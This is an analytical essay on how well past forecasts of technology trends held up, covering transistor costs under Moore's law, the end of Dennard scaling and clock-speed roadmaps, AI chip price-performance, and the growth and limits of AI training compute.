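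For the newest generations, the inputs to this calculation are uncertain. SemiAnalysis estimated that wafers cost about 35% more at 3 nanometres, against the 56% gain in density, which made transistors roughly 15% cheaper. It called this the weakest improvement from a major process in more than 50 years. For 2 nanometres, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relays one report that wafer prices would rise 10% to 20% and another that they would rise 50%, to $30,000. With a 15% gain in density, the smaller increase would leave the price of a transistor within about 4% of its old level, while the larger would raise it by about 30%. Jones, whose firm sells cost models of the industry, expected most large customers to pay less than $30,000.

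Large AI chips fare worse, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that manufacturing a billion transistors on such a chip costs about $5.40 with TSMC's 5-nanometre process and will cost around $11 with A16, the successor to its 2-nanometre process. These estimates come from a proprietary model, the A16 figure has a wide range, and Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than in the exact amounts. But even the optimistic estimates for 2 nanometres fall far short of the old trend, in which the cost per transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year. Analysts disagree about whether that trend ended in 2012 or later, but no estimate for the newest processes supports using it now.

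### Predictions of the end

Engineers and executives have predicted the end of Moore's law for most of its history. Mark Bohr of Intel joked that the end was always ten years away. Some of the predictions that gave a date can be checked against what happened, including one Intel made in 2003, which Ganssle's *The Demise of Moore's Law?* (2015) recounts.

| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
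| Around 1960 | Moore: wafers wider than three-quarters of an inch will yield no working chips | Wrong. Wafers reached 12 inches |
| 1975 | Moore: doubling will slow from one year to two by about 1980 | Right about the rate, about five years late |
| Late 1970s | Chipmakers: printing circuits with light will stop working by the mid-1980s | Wrong. The newest chips still depend on it |
| 2003 | Intel: progress will end shortly after the 16 nm generation | Wrong for density, which kept rising |
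| 2005 | Moore: no end in sight, looking "a decade or so ahead" | Right. Two-year generations lasted until 2014 |
| 2015 | Moore: the law will peter out within a decade or so | Broadly right, as density gains fell to 15% a generation |
| 2015 | Intel: the law will last at least another ten years | Wrong for two-year doubling, by Intel's own estimate in 2023 |
| 2016 | Bill Holt of Intel: a new kind of device must enter service within four or five years | Wrong. Chipmakers reshaped the silicon transistor instead |

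Most of the failed predictions were based on a physical obstacle that forecasters assumed nobody would find a way round. Moore himself made the earliest of these mistakes. He had good evidence that larger silicon crystals had too many flaws, but crystal growers then learned to make better ones. He also mocked the opposite error of assuming that a trend will continue indefinitely. In his 1975 talk, he observed that wafers had been growing as fast as chips, and a colleague later calculated that at this rate wafers would be 57 inches across by 2000.

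Intel's 2003 prediction was slightly more accurate than the table suggests. Manufacturers now sell "2 nm" processes, but neighbouring transistor gates in the "5 nm" generation were still 48 nanometres apart. Process names fell below 16 nanometres without every dimension shrinking in proportion, so density has continued to rise partly for reasons other than smaller dimensions.

Economic warnings have held up better. In 1995 Moore calculated that if the chip industry kept growing at its old rate, it would rise from 0.1% of world output in 1986 to 1% by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025. He concluded that growth would have to slow while equipment costs kept climbing, and thought this at least as serious as the technical obstacles. The Chip Letter estimates that the industry's share in 2023 was about 0.25%. Growth slowed even sooner than Moore had suggested, and the cost per transistor stopped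 falling well before engineers ran out of ways to increase density.

One forecast is still untested. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's current technology roadmap, said in 2020 that chipmakers would reach the limit of printing finer features around 2029, after which they could increase density only by stacking transistors in layers.

### A prediction that became a target

Ethan Mollick, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in 2006 that much of the law's apparent accuracy came from revision. In his account, the law changed as the industry did, and people later remembered a series of different predictions as a single one that had come true. Moore predicted a doubling every year in 1965 and revised it to every two years in 1975. Memory chips then became the usual test, and from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s their density doubled about every 26 months. People called that Moore's law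 too, and they also used the name for an 18-month doubling in speed.

Mollick also found that Moore's 1975 chart has no points between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that it was difficult to find chips from those years that came close to the limit of what manufacturers could make. Leaving those years out was reasonable for a chart of what was possible, but Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, reprinted the chart in two widely read magazine articles in 1977 without explaining that it showed only chips near that limit. Readers took it as a record of chips in general. The line would have looked much less regular with the missing years included.

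This is a good argument against treating sixty years of progress as the success of one forecast. It is weaker against the two-year rate, which Moore published in advance and which described processors fairly well until the 2010s. The usual reply to Mollick is that the law's accuracy doesn't matter, because it worked as a target. Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, said in 2002 that it was "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into". But that cannot explain the early years, because Moore told Mollick that he doubted anyone was planning a business around his 1975 prediction.

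A target is unusually valuable in chipmaking because no company can introduce a new generation alone. It needs new printing machines, light-sensitive chemicals, measuring instruments and design software from different suppliers, all ready at about the same time. A supplier that finishes two years early has to wait for customers, and one that finishes late delays everyone else. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, an American research consortium, sponsored a shared roadmap that gave dates for each requirement and later became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The roadmap let suppliers invest with some confidence that customers would be ready, and let chipmakers design products for manufacturing processes that did not yet exist.

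The roadmap's sponsors wanted to speed the industry up, and the interval between generations did fall from three years to two in the mid-1990s. Moore thought that awareness of the trend had caused the acceleration, because once companies recognised a three-year pace, each tried to get ahead of its competitors by moving to a new generation in two. But Flamm notes that Intel also adopted a two-year cycle partly to catch up with the memory makers, having fallen two or three years behind them by around 1990. Competition had also enforced the pace before there was a roadmap. When most American companies were late with a new generation of memory chips around 1980, Japanese companies delivered theirs on time and took the market.

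The roadmap also could not keep the trend going once doing so became too expensive. The larger wafers it called for never arrived, Intel and others reportedly withdrew around 2012, and the last official edition was incomplete.

Meanwhile, each doubling required more effort. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They measured research effort as spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, so the figure allows for rising pay. An 18-fold increase over about four decades is roughly 7% a year, so the steady doubling came from exponentially growing research effort. The cost of a factory also grew, doubling about every four years by an industry rule of thumb.

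### The price of AI computing

AI chips have become better value even though transistors have not become much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that their price-performance, the computing power bought per dollar after inflation, has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total computing power of all the AI chips sold by the money spent on them.

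Price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In Epoch AI's data, Blackwell systems accounted for about four-fifths of spending by the last quarter of 2025, and the newest of them provided 2.3 times as much computing per dollar as the H100 and H200 chips they replaced. The average growth rate therefore depends heavily on the end date. If 2026 and the first half of 2027 are as flat as the period before mid-2024, the average since the start of 2023 will fall from 49% a year to about 29%. The record also covers less than three years, whereas the hindcasts of other technologies used at least five yearly changes.

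Older estimates are lower. In Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, which covers 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years, or 32% a year. For the GPUs that AI researchers typically used, it doubled every 2.07 years, or 40% a year. Over five years, price-performance improves fourfold at 32% a year and sevenfold at 49%. This difference does not yet establish a trend break, because the older study compared individual chips by release date while the newer one averages over all buyers' spending, and a single generation accounts for most of the recent gain.

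Much higher figures usually come from counting less precise arithmetic as if it were the same work. One common version of "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has the performance of graphics chips doubling about every 13 months. As *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out, that version compares older chips working with 16-bit numbers to newer ones working with 4-bit numbers. This nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Shorter numbers do help AI, which often doesn't need precise arithmetic, but designers who have gone from 16 bits to 4 can't make many more such cuts.

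By Nvidia's own account, little of the recent progress came from better transistors. In 2023 its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that the speed at which a single chip could run AI models had risen more than 1,000-fold in a decade, and he attributed only a factor of 2.5 to improved manufacturing. Shorter number formats had contributed over six times as much, and most of the rest came from circuits designed for AI. The 49% rate is therefore not a continuation of Moore's law, and sixty years of transistor data are little help in predicting how long that rate will last.

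Epoch AI's price-performance series stops at the end of 2025, so it cannot show whether shortages in 2026 disrupted the trend. There was certainly upward pressure on costs. TSMC planned to raise prices for its 3- to 7-nanometre processes by single-digit percentages for 2026. According to Bajarin, by April buyers had reserved essentially all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, into 2028.

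The price of an AI chip also depends on its seller's margin. Bajarin puts gross margins at around 75%, so a chip sells for about four times what it costs to make. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the price would halve and price-performance would double without any technical progress. A forecaster who extends the 49% trend is therefore assuming something about Nvidia's pricing power as well as its engineering.

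## Dennard scaling: a trend that stopped within a few years

For about thirty years, each generation of smaller transistors was also faster and used less energy per operation. Engineers call the rule behind this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. These improvements let engineers raise a processor's clock speed, the number of steps it takes each second, while fitting more transistors onto the chip. Around 2004 clock speeds stopped rising, although transistor counts kept growing. The physical cause had been published in 1974, so the episode is a good test of whether knowing why a trend must end helps forecasters predict when it will end.

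### The 1974 rule

A transistor is a switch. A voltage on its gate, an electrode that a thin insulating layer separates from the silicon, lets current flow or stops it. Each time a circuit switches on and off, it fills and empties a small store of electric charge, and this uses energy. The power is:

power = C × V² × f

Here C is capacitance (the charge stored per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switching cycles per second.

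Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor. For a traditional chip generation, which multiplies lengths by 0.7, the steps are:

- Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.7.
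- Voltage falls to 0.7, so V² falls to 0.49.
- Current also falls to 0.7. The time needed to switch is capacitance times voltage divided by current, which is 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.7, so the frequency can rise by a factor of 1 / 0.7 = 1.43.
- Power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49.
- Area per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

Power and area fall by the same proportion, so power per square millimetre stays the same. A chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, run them 43% faster and produce no more heat. Dennard and colleagues checked the theory by building transistors with an insulating layer one-fifth as thick as usual. Their electrical behaviour matched that of the larger transistors once the researchers divided the larger transistors' voltage and current by five.

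The result depends on lowering the voltage. If voltage stays fixed while everything else scales as before, power per transistor stays the same (0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1). Each transistor still takes up only 0.49 of its former area, so power density roughly doubles every generation. After five generations it would be about 35 times as high.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage reaches a threshold. It switches faster the further the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so engineers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold or accept a slower chip. Even below the threshold, a small current called leakage flows through the transistor, and this current grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

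Borkar (1999), who ran Intel's circuit research laboratory, estimated how quickly this would become a problem in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*. He started from Intel's 250-nanometre process, which had a threshold of 450 millivolts. At a chip's working temperature, lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts multiplies leakage by about ten. Lowering it by 15% a generation would therefore increase each transistor's leakage about fivefold. After allowing for the larger number of transistors and the lower supply voltage, he expected the whole chip's leakage power to rise about fivefold per generation too. At that rate, leakage power that starts at 1% of switching power exceeds it in three generations.

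Dennard and colleagues had noticed this exception to their rule. How steeply the current falls once the voltage is below the threshold depends on temperature and does not improve as the transistor shrinks. They considered lowering the temperature in proportion to the dimensions, but for their fivefold reduction that would mean cooling a chip from room temperature to roughly −210°C. The cold would also change how easily electrons move through the silicon and upset the rest of the scaling. They concluded that designers would have to accept the leakage, which in 1974 mattered mainly for memory chips.

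By the early 2000s, leakage mattered for processors. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, explains that designers had come to set the threshold voltage as a compromise. A lower threshold wastes more power through leakage, while a higher one requires a higher supply voltage to keep the same speed. The best balance puts leakage at around 30% of switching power, so the heavy leakage of fast chips was deliberate. With the threshold fixed, lowering the supply voltage saves energy but makes the chip slower. From the 130-nanometre generation onwards, which reached the market around 2001, supply voltage fell slowly if at all.

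The insulating layer under the gate also could not get much thinner. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the limit at about seven atoms, below which a significant current leaks through. Chipmakers avoided this limit in 2007 with a new insulator, often based on hafnium, that works at a greater thickness. They found no comparable solution to the threshold problem.

### Bending the rule before it broke

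Chipmakers had not followed Dennard's rule closely even while voltages were falling. They kept the supply voltage at 5 volts for four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. They could do this because they had just moved to CMOS circuits, which cut a processor's power use to about a tenth.

Chipmakers also raised clock speeds faster than Dennard scaling allows. Borkar found that the frequency of Intel's processors had doubled every generation instead of rising by 43%. Faster transistors supplied a factor of about 1.4, according to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), a chapter of the industry's shared roadmap. The other factor of 1.4 came from dividing the processor's work into shorter steps, so that fewer transistors had to switch in sequence during each clock cycle.

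If voltage falls to 0.7 of its previous value but frequency doubles, power density rises by 40% a generation. According to the roadmap, voltage had lagged too, falling only to 0.85. Power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.85² × 2, or about 1.01, and power density doubles, as it would with a fixed voltage and the normal increase in clock speed. Horowitz and colleagues instead found that voltage roughly kept pace with transistor size from 1994 until the 130-nanometre generation. They attribute most of a 30-fold rise in power density to fast clocks and other design choices made for performance. In both accounts, power density was rising well before voltage stopped falling.

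For years this did little harm because processors had started out cool. A chip that uses a few watts can use ten times as much if the computer has a bigger heat sink and a fan. But Mark Horowitz told a 2014 conference that desktop and server processors had reached a limit of around 100 watts in the mid-2000s (Lipsky 2014, *ISSCC Keynote*). In his paper for that talk, *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014), Horowitz blamed the drive for performance combined with the end of voltage scaling for making power, rather than the number of transistors, the main limit on computing performance.

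### Clock-speed forecasts and Intel's plan

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) forecast the highest clock speeds for about the next 15 years. At first the forecasts did well. Design & Reuse (2001) reported that processor makers were reaching the 2.1 GHz (2.1 billion ticks a second) that the 1999 edition had forecast for 2001.

Later editions did much worse. The forecasts from the 2001 edition come from Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), those from 2003 from a talk by the engineer Peter Zeitzoff, and the 2007 figures from ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007). The last column shows the normal clock speed of Intel's leading desktop processors, excluding the short bursts of extra speed that later chips allow.

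| Year | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | 2007 edition | Intel's leading desktop chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 3.1 GHz | 3.0 GHz | | 3.2 GHz |
| 2005 | 5.2 GHz | 5.2 GHz | | 3.8 GHz |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 9.3 GHz | 4.7 GHz | 3.0 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 15.1 GHz | 5.9 GHz | about 3.5 GHz |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 23.0 GHz | 7.3 GHz | about 3.5 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 39.7 GHz | 9.2 GHz | about 4 GHz |

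A few specialised chips were faster. In 2007, IBM sold a server processor that ran at 4.7 GHz, the speed that year's edition started from. But the earlier forecasts were too high whichever chip is used for comparison. The 2001 edition was too high by a factor of seven for 2016, and the 2003 edition by a factor of ten.

The 2003 edition is particularly strange because it raised the clock forecasts while giving up most of the expected fall in voltage. The 2001 edition had forecast that high-performance chips would run at 0.7 volts by 2007 and 0.4 volts by 2016. Reaching 0.4 volts required a threshold voltage of 3 millivolts and a thousandfold rise in leakage, so the transistors would barely have switched off. The 2003 edition changed the voltages to 1.1 and 0.8, which proved far more realistic. For 2007, the higher voltage and faster clock together imply 3.4 times as much power as the 2001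 forecasts did for the same capacitance.

Intel had staked its main product line on similar expectations. When it launched the Pentium 4 in late 2000, it said the design would eventually reach 10 GHz. The chip divided each instruction into about twice as many steps as its predecessor did. It therefore did less work per clock cycle but could run at a much higher clock speed, a design that made sense only if clock speeds kept rising.

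The 90-nanometre version arrived in early 2004, ran very hot and was hardly faster. *CPU clock speed*, a comparison of processors by generation, notes that long after its introduction Intel was still releasing faster chips made with the old 130-nanometre process, up to 3.46 GHz. Chips made with the new process eventually reached 3.8 GHz, a gain of 10%. By Dennard's rule the gain should have been 43%, and earlier generations had usually brought 100%. In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor, and turned to chips with two processors each. Later that year it also dropped a 4 GHz Pentium 4 it had already announced.

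Intel recovered partly because it had a second line of processors that did not depend on the trend. Its laptop chips had to save battery power, so their designers had aimed for more work per clock cycle at lower clock speeds. Intel based the desktop processors that replaced the Pentium 4 in 2006 on these laptop designs.

The roadmap committee took longer to lower its forecast. In July 2005, more than a year after Intel cancelled Tejas, committee member Robert Doering of Texas Instruments said that the proposed new edition was "significantly more aggressive" on several measures of scaling. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) reports that he also spoke of growing difficulties. The edition that followed still projected that clock speeds would rise by 17% a year until 2022. The committee didn't cut the rate until 2007, when it lowered it to 8% a year, or at most about 1.25-fold per generation.

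Even that forecast was higher than the group's members believed. Kahng, who helped write the forecasts, recalls in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013) that clock speeds were already visibly levelling off. The group still forecast growth because it feared that a flat forecast would stall improvements in transistors and circuits that other products needed. To keep the chip's power constant on paper, it added what Kahng calls a "magic" assumption that designers would cut the share of circuits switching at any moment by 5% a year.

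By 2013 the expected growth in clock speed was down to 4% a year. *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design* (Kogge, 2011), a set of lecture slides that Kogge later updated, has a table of the 2013 projections, which put the maximum clock speed at 6.2 GHz in 2024. Intel sold a desktop processor in 2024 that could reach 6.2 GHz, but only in short bursts.

### Several cores, idle transistors and parallel chips

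Chipmakers used their extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two cores that each run at half the frequency and half the voltage can do as much work as one core at full speed, and by the power equation they use 2 × ½ × ½² = ¼ of the power. The real saving is smaller because the threshold voltage prevents designers from halving the supply voltage, but adding cores was still the most effective way to get more computing from a fixed amount of power.

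Adding cores only helps if programmers can divide the work. Until 2004 an old program ran faster on each new computer without anyone changing it. To use several cores, programmers had to find parts of a program that could run at the same time, and many programs have parts that cannot. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times faster.

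Adding more cores did not solve the heat problem either. With voltage and clock speed both fixed, a new generation only cuts power per transistor to 0.7 times its previous level, while twice as many transistors fit into the same area. A chip of the same size with every transistor running at full speed would therefore use 43% more power. To stay within the old power limit, designers can run only about 70% of the chip at full speed after one generation and 34% after three. De (2016) calls the result the "dark silicon" era, in which companies can afford to manufacture more transistors than they can switch on at once. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reported that the cost of a given function was falling faster than its power use, so a chip of constant price used more and more power.

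A tight power limit makes circuits built for one kind of task much more attractive. The roadmap had noted in 2001 that hardware designed for a single task could be up to 10,000 times more power-efficient than a general-purpose processor, and forecast that specialised circuits would take up more of future chips. Graphics processors already suited a tight power limit because they contain a very large number of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel at modest clock speeds. They also suit neural network training, which consists mostly of multiplications that can run side by side. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, has nearly 17,000 such units and runs at just under 2 GHz, about the speed of a desktop processor from 2001.

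Some trends that seemed to depend on clock speed continued after it stopped rising. Kogge's data on the ten fastest supercomputers show clock speeds levelling off from 2004 while total performance continued to roughly double every year, because builders added cores instead. Extrapolating the earlier trends would have given about the right total performance for a supercomputer, but would soon have badly overestimated the speed of a single processor, which was what mattered to owners of software that could not run in parallel.

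### Warnings and timing

Warnings came years before Dennard scaling ended. Dennard and colleagues identified the leakage problem thirty years ahead. Five years ahead, Borkar calculated that if trends continued, a processor that used 100 watts in 1999 would use 2,000 watts in 2010, or about 10,000 if voltage stopped falling. Three years ahead, the roadmap stated that clock speeds could not keep doubling every generation, and that chips designed in the existing way would exceed their power limits more than 20-fold by the end of the forecast period. It also predicted processors with several cores.

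None of these people predicted that clock speeds would stop rising. Borkar expected designers to limit power by making chips smaller, and he recommended lowering the voltage further despite the leakage. The roadmap forecast both more cores and faster clocks. In its forecast, the doubling would end mainly because designers could not divide a processor's work into much shorter steps, and faster transistors would then continue to raise clock speeds by 17% a year.

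Forecasters had some reason to be optimistic. Clock-speed forecasts had been accurate until about 2003, and the industry had escaped an earlier power crisis in the 1980s by switching to CMOS, so engineers could reasonably expect to overcome supposed limits again. The roadmap also served two conflicting purposes. Kahng's 2002 slides list "requirement" against "prediction" among the committee's tensions, since suppliers used its figures as targets. A committee that sets targets has little reason to publish figures that would discourage its members from trying, so the figures were not designed to serve outsiders as neutral forecasts.

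Even in hindsight, sources differ on when Dennard scaling ended. Horowitz and colleagues say voltage reductions slowed at the 130-nanometre generation, Kogge puts the turning point in 2004, and *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* dates the halt to 2007. They differ partly because voltage levelled off before clock speed did.

Borkar's figures allowed a rough estimate, in advance, of when the old trends would have to change. Growth in power from 100 to 2,000 watts over 11 years is 31% a year, or a doubling about every two and a half years. He considered 100 to 200 watts a realistic limit for a processor. If he was right, at least one of the old trends had to change by about 2002, and they could not all continue to 2010.

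That estimate depended on both physics and what customers would pay for cooling. An H100 uses up to 700 watts because buyers of AI chips accept expensive cooling that buyers of desktop computers would not. The mechanism also didn't determine which of several trends would stop, since designers could have limited power with smaller chips, fewer active transistors or slower clocks. In 1999 a forecaster could have predicted with some confidence that chips would reach a power limit within a few years, but had much less basis for predicting that clock speed would stop rising.

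## Training compute: fast growth whose measured rate keeps being revised

AI developers have increased the compute in their largest training runs much faster than chips have improved. Estimates of the growth rate since 2012 range from just over 2 times a year to more than 11, depending on which models and years the researchers included.

### The 3.4-month doubling

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez made the first influential estimate in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They gathered 15 well-known AI systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had given enough detail to estimate how much. The systems ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that DeepMind published in late 2017. Training compute rose 300,000-fold over that period. In the best-fitting trend, it doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5-fold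 a year.

Where a paper described a model fully, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their maximum speed, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. AlexNet ran for about five and a half days on two graphics chips, each capable of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second, so the estimate is:

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

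Counting the operations used to train AlexNet directly gives 4.7 × 10^17. Other estimates were much rougher. For Google's 2016 translation system, "AI and Compute" started from the training time of a research version and multiplied by 32, because the production version had taken somewhere between 10 and 100 times as much computation. Either end of that range still gives a doubling time of between 3 and 4 months from AlexNet to the translation system.

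Training compute also started from a very low base. Until 2014 most researchers trained on one to eight graphics chips, because few had the software to use more. They then moved to 10 to 100 chips, and after 2016 new methods let them use far more. By 2018 the largest runs used hardware that cost several million dollars. Going from two chips to thousands took five years and a modest budget, but repeating that increase would cost a laboratory far more.

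OpenAI thought the trend might continue for several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, was less cautious at a congressional hearing: "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years".

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, soon calculated when the growth would become unaffordable. Compute was rising about tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at around $10 million, including preliminary experiments. At that rate, the largest experiment would cost $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, 1% of American output, in 5 or 6 years. Specialised chips that made computing another thousand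 times cheaper would add 3 or 4 years. Carey concluded that the trend could last 10 years at most, and might end much sooner if AI proved less useful than people hoped.

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel questioned many people's reading of the trend as a sign that very capable AI would arrive sooner. He pointed out that if compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit had also produced less progress than they realised, and that faster growth would end sooner. In other fields, such as drug development, researchers usually treat rapidly rising inputs as bad news.

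### How the 2018 line fared

AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days (the unit in the OpenAI analysis), or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Doubling that every 3.4 months from October 2017 gives the forecasts below. The actual figures for GPT-3 and Google's PaLM are calculated from details their developers published. PaLM, for example, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate.

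| Model | Date | 2018 line | Actual training compute | Line too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 280 times |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 1 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3,800 times |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of training) | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^25 | 1,000 times |

These errors are so large that the choice of starting point hardly matters. Even if AlphaGo Zero was an outlier and the line should start ten times lower, the forecast for GPT-4 is still 100 times too high. The trend had already broken by the time OpenAI published it. GPT-3 came two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero and used only about twice as much compute, while the line implied more than 500 times as much.

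Carey was right that the growth could not last, but it stopped well before spending reached the limit Carey identified. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, one five-hundredth of the $20 billion Carey thought a technology company could afford. Companies did not yet see a reason to spend far more.

Garfinkel was right about compute but has so far been wrong about progress. GPT-3 used only twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero but was far more useful, because it learned from text instead of learning to play Go. A data series that tracks the largest training run of any kind therefore combines projects that got very different results from their compute.

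### Later estimates

Researchers lowered the estimated rate once they had data on more systems and more years. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts with data up to mid-2021, found a doubling time of 6.2 months since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) then studied 123 systems going back to the 1950s. It included systems that were historically important, widely cited or record-holders on a common benchmark, whether or not they had used much compute for their time.

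"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" (2022) divides the history into three eras. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. After researchers took up deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, it doubled about every 6 months. From late 2015, a separate group of models appeared, mostly from big companies, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the same date. Compute within this group grew more slowly, doubling about every 10 months.

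| Estimate | Systems covered | Doubling time | Multiple per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Compute-heavy systems, 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5 | 205,000 times |
| *Transformative AI and Compute* | Systems from 2012 to mid-2021 | 6.2 months | 3.8 | 820 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | Deep learning era, to 2022 | 6 months | 4 | 1,024 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | Late 2015 to 2022 | 10 months | 2.3 | 64 times |
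| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 | 3,125 times |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Sevilla's two rates overlap in time and differ only because they count different models. Someone forecasting the largest runs in 2022 should apparently have used the slower rate, which would have led them to expect far too little growth.

Epoch AI, whose founders include several of the same researchers, later recommended a growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year for the training compute of frontier models, and now gives 5. It fits the trend to language models that were among the five largest at release, and estimates that training compute for such models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

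Starting the series in 2020 raises the measured growth rate, because the largest training run had barely grown in the years just before. From AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, which outside estimates put at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest run grew about 3,100-fold, or 2.8 times a year. Some of the fivefold growth in language models probably came from their developers catching up with the amounts of compute that other AI projects had already used, much as researchers after 2012 were catching up with the hardware available to them. Restricting the series to language models is still reasonable, since forecasters now care about those models.

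### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the useful speed of each chip and the length of the run. Two of Epoch AI's other figures allow a rough split. Training costs have risen 3.5 times a year, so the remaining factor, 5 / 3.5 = 1.43, came from getting more computing per dollar. This is close to Epoch AI's direct estimates of price-performance. Runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Dividing the growth in cost by 1.4 leaves 2.5, the yearly growth in the value of chips running at the same time:

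5 = 2.5 (more chips) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.43 (better value chips)

In orders of magnitude per year, these are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.15, so buying more chips accounts for over half of the growth and longer runs for about a fifth. Epoch AI puts the share from longer runs at about a third since 2018, so the split depends on the period measured.

This growth was probably hard to sustain, because the machines used for training improved more slowly. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year, while their cost had doubled every 13 months. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* reports that the number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year. If the compute used in training runs grew fivefold a year while machine performance grew 2.5-fold, the difference is a factor of 2,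 and longer runs explain a factor of 1.4. The rest must have come from other changes, such as using a larger part of each machine, joining several machines together or switching to less precise arithmetic, none of which can continue for long.

Computing hardware has recently grown faster. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. The largest is currently Colossus 2 in Memphis, with capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. Each H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so at 33% utilisation the site could supply about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, eight times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Its owner has many other uses for that capacity, but hardware does not currently prevent a much larger training run.

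### The limit on run length

Longer runs are the easiest part of the growth to predict, because beyond a certain length a developer does better by waiting. Suppose a company wants a model ready by a fixed date. If it starts a month later, it loses a month of computing, but it can begin with better chips and training methods and benefit from them for the entire run. For a run of L years, the useful result is proportional to:

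L × e^(−gL)

Here g is the combined logarithmic growth rate of hardware and training methods. The first factor rises with the length of the run, and the second falls because a longer run has to start with older technology. The product is largest when L = 1/g.

Epoch AI used median growth rates of 1.35x a year for hardware and 3x a year for algorithms. This gives g = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40, so the best training run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs would reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029 because the growth rates are uncertain. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length is less than six months.

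Under the formula, the limit is also gradual. Runs of six and 12 months both produce only about 6% less than an 8.6-month run, but the six-month run uses 30% less chip time than the 8.6-month run, while the 12-month run uses 40% more. A company that has to pay for its chips, or wants them for something else, therefore has a good reason to stop well before nine months, so run lengths are more likely to level off early than late.

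When they do, developers will have to increase the computing power of the chips in a run 5-fold a year to maintain the trend, up from about 3.6-fold. If they stay at about 3.6-fold, training compute will grow about 580-fold over five years instead of 3,125-fold. The change would be hard to notice in the first year, because the difference would be only 1.4-fold and individual estimates are often off by more than that.

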